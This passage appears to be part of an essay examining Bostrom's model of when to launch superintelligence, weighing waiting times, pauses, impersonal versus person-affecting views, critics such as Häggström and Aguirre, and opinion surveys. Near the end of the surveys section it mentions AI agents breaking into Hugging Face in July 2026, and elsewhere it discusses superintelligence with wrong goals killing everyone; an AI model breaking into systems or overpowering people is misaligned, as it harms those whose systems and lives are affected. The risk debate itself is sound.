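Bostrom does not claim that anyone should accept a 97 per cent risk. At that level, life expectancy would be 42 years, but only because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years slightly outweighs a 97 per cent chance of immediate death. He has told critics that the model shows what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. According to the paper, its analysis does not by itself support any policy.

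### How long to wait

A civilisation can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. Waiting raises life expectancy until the remaining risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m1 is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 per cent. The formula gives these waiting times:

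| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Remaining risk at which waiting stops paying (p*) | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

A long wait makes sense only if safety work advances at a moderate pace or the risk is extremely high. Otherwise, a short wait is enough if the work is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

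The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die several decades from now. Using 0.75 per cent in the formula lengthens the wait for a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year from 9.4 years to about 20. The right figure lies in between, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

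Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is discounting, which values years less the further away they are. Discounting at 3 per cent a year lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years, because the centuries that superintelligence might add count for less. The second is quality of life. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. Even an infinitely good life would only reduce the wait to 3.6 years, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

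The third refinement is that each extra year of life may be worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. If the discount rate and the doubled quality of life are kept, a typical estimate of this effect from health economics raises the wait from 6.7 to about 8.4 years. Even with this more cautious assumption, the risk at launch is still about 21 per cent, which most people would consider enormous.

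### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may progress faster once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available from any pause between then and full deployment. He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. He expects safety progress to be very fast for the first weeks or months of the pause, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that.

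Suppose the risk is 50 per cent when AGI becomes available, then falls at a rate of 90 per cent a year for three months, 50 per cent a year for the next twelve, and 10 per cent a year from then on. After 15 months the risk is about 14 per cent. When progress is 10 per cent a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 19 per cent, so under the simple timing model it is better to launch at that point than to wait longer.

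This is why he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage so that researchers can begin the productive pause sooner.

Safety tests would let the length of the pause depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But these tests are much better at identifying a very dangerous system than at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They are also useless if a company or government has already decided to launch regardless of the results.

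Bostrom's advice assumes that whoever gets close to superintelligence can still stop. A pause at the last moment gives the most safety per month of delay, but rivals also have the strongest reason to keep going at that point. He prefers that a leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He says, however, that any current lead is only a few months.

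A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but he lists many ways it could go wrong. It might come too early, drive the work into secret or military projects, or require an oppressive enforcement system. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, leading to explosive progress when it ended.

A civilisation could also stop just short of superintelligence by repeatedly putting off the decision, so that a temporary halt becomes permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition among several rivals would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it under a single dominant power or an international body.

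### Counting people who do not exist yet

Much of Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that every century of delay in settling the nearby galaxies could lose about 10^38 potential human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

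If the usable future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of the future's value. In the simple timing model for existing people, 2.5 per cent die each year, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about five months. The two papers give very different advice because they count different people, so they don't contradict each other.

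The impersonal view can justify a very long halt, but a permanent one is harder to defend. Bostrom has classed permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, because a surviving civilisation might never achieve most of what it could have. How much it would lose depends on what is possible without superintelligence. Let f be the value of the best future below the threshold, as a fraction of the value of a future with safe superintelligence. If extinction has a value of zero and the halt can last, staying below is better when

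f > 1 − p

where p is the lowest risk the civilisation can reach by preparing. If f is 0.95, it should stay below whenever that risk is above 5 per cent. If f is 0.01, it should launch unless the risk is above 99 per cent.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks f is very small. He and Yudkowsky want governments to ban advanced AI now, and they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. But Soares has argued that giving up superintelligence for ever would probably make the future orders of magnitude worse. In his view, a very good future needs superintelligence to solve problems that human minds can't and to develop new kinds of minds and experiences. However, a superintelligence with the wrong goals could make everything within its reach worthless.

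Soares guessed that if humans never built superintelligence and no aliens overpowered them, there was about an 80 per cent chance of a future at least as good as flourishing human civilisations across space, though he called his numbers very rough. With numbers like these, the impersonal view can be demanding. If a galaxy of happy people is worth only 1 per cent of the best possible future, it implies that we should risk that galaxy on a launch with a 98 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who finds that absurd may doubt that value should be added up in this way, or that the best futures are so much better.

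### Arguments for staying below

Aguirre argued for stopping short of a singularity because he thought limited AI could provide almost everything people want. In *Close the Gates*, he pointed to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger and providing clean water, as the nearest thing to an agreed list of what people want from technology. He argued that limited systems could probably help with all of these goals, and that people had barely begun to use the systems that already existed.

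He then considered what might require more powerful AI. Curing all diseases, reversing ageing and developing fusion power would be clear gains, though limited AI might also achieve them, but more slowly. Designer organisms, molecular manufacturing and mind uploading could do great harm as well as good, and nobody has institutions ready to control them. He argued that superhuman advice and planning would amount to machines telling people what to do. He thought the race was largely for power, and saw no reason why everyone else should let the companies have it.

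His claim is plausible for hunger and clean water but harder to establish for ageing. Bostrom's main reason for haste would mostly disappear if limited AI cured ageing within 20 years, but if the cure took 200 years, nearly everyone alive today would die first. *Keep the Future Human* goes further, promising in *Engineering the future* "all of the benefits without the risks" if AI remains a human tool, a claim that no evidence from today's AI could establish.

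Aguirre also argued that a civilisation that waits can still build superintelligence later, but one that loses control of it can't go back. He added that "almost everyone" would still benefit after a delay. That may be true if we count future generations, but at current death rates about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. His argument works better on the impersonal view, where those deaths matter greatly but extinction also prevents every later generation from existing.

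The Swedish mathematician Häggström, whom Bostrom had strongly influenced, wrote one of the angriest replies to the timing paper. His *Full speed ahead!* objects that the paper ignores future generations and treats people as if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and that overriding that preference for their own good would be a kind of paternalism he rejects.

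Häggström also complained that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and Häggström concedes that this may be asking too much, but he wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to letting a few companies decide. But restraint also harms people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if superintelligence had come sooner. Future generations can't consent to either choice. A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't remove the conflict between the old and the young, or between people alive now and future generations.

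Bostrom has answered several of these criticisms in discussions of the paper. He says he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated moral position, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also points out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Häggström anticipated the first answer and called it a way to avoid responsibility, since Bostrom chose which analysis to publish first. That is a fair complaint about the paper's likely influence, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

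Critics in those discussions raised a harder case, a treatment that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as for a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 3 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Yet almost everybody would call the treatment monstrous, and the launch seems worse, because it would probably leave nobody to continue the species. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the treatment would have very unequal results. Both differences are real, but neither explains why raising the average should make it acceptable to gamble with everyone's life.

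### What surveys have found

Polls can partly show whether a majority would consent. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute and YouGov polled about 1,100 American voters, and 63 per cent said regulation should actively try to prevent superintelligence. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

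The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, surveyed 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

Organisations that favour limits on AI commissioned all three polls. The phrase "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with and doesn't commit anyone to a permanent halt. Respondents also didn't have to weigh a stated chance of catastrophe against centuries of healthy life, which is the choice in Bostrom's model. The polls are good evidence that people in two countries don't want companies to rush, but weak evidence about whether they would want to stay below the threshold for ever, and they don't cover most of the world's population.

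AI researchers seem more willing to continue. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster. In a separate survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers, for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 70 per cent opposed a halt to AGI research lasting until there were full methods of control. Researchers know more about AI than the public does, but many of their careers depend on AI research continuing.

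Their estimates of the danger also depend on wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Others got a narrower question about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, so neither number is reliable enough to use in a model as a measurement. All of these surveys came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

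### What universality would change

Even if every technological species eventually built superintelligence, it wouldn't follow that any of them should. The Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, but that doesn't make the outcome desirable. Aguirre argues that calling superintelligence inevitable also keeps people from seeing the alternatives. Inevitability does change which choices are available, but a civilisation that can't halt for ever can still decide how long to wait and how to prepare.

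A longer planned halt isn't always safer. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if a civilisation launches now, 10 per cent if it launches after ten years of preparation, and 2 per cent if it launches after 50 years. Suppose also that each year has a 1 per cent chance of a careless project breaking the halt, with a 50 per cent risk of extinction. The total risk is then about 14 per cent with a planned halt of ten years, but 21 per cent with one of 50 years, because the longer halt has a 39 per cent chance of failing early. If the yearly chance of a breach were only 0.1 per cent, the longer halt would be safer, with a total risk of about 4 per cent compared with 10 per cent for the shorter one. A civilisation that expects its restraint to fail should therefore make sure that even a careless project would use the best available safety methods.

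Knowing what happened to other species would also matter. Suppose astronomers learned of ten species that had built superintelligence, and eight had died out as a result. A simple statistical rule for someone who starts with no opinion adds one to the number of extinctions and one to the number of survivals, so the next species' risk would be 9 in 12, or 75 per cent. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait under Bostrom's simple timing model would then be about 13 years, and the impersonal view could justify a vastly longer one. The next species might do better by learning from the others' mistakes, but it would need evidence that it had learned from them before assuming a lower risk.

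Nobody has a sample of civilisations that would show how often AI destroys them. Garrett's claim that AI usually ends civilisations is an assumption, and a silent sky fits several other explanations equally well. Soares made what he called a wild guess that about a third of technological species accidentally destroy themselves with AI. Finding thriving machines around another star wouldn't settle the matter either, because they might have killed the species that built them.

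Permanent restraint carries a further risk if other species build superintelligence and spread through space. Soares put the chance that aliens or their machines would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence at about 80 per cent. He also expected the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away. If he is right about the distance, halting for a million years would add very little to this danger, so the argument only counts against a permanent halt.

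The person-affecting argument for haste also varies between species, because it depends on how soon their members would otherwise die. If a species' members had 1,000 years left on average and would have 35,000 with superintelligence, the break-even risk would still be 97 per cent, because the ratio is the same as for humans. But if launching now carried a 50 per cent risk that fell by a tenth each year, then under the timing model they would wait about 38 years, until the risk was below 1 per cent, whereas humans would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 per cent. Bostrom accepts that a cure for ageing without superintelligence would also give humans reason to wait longer.
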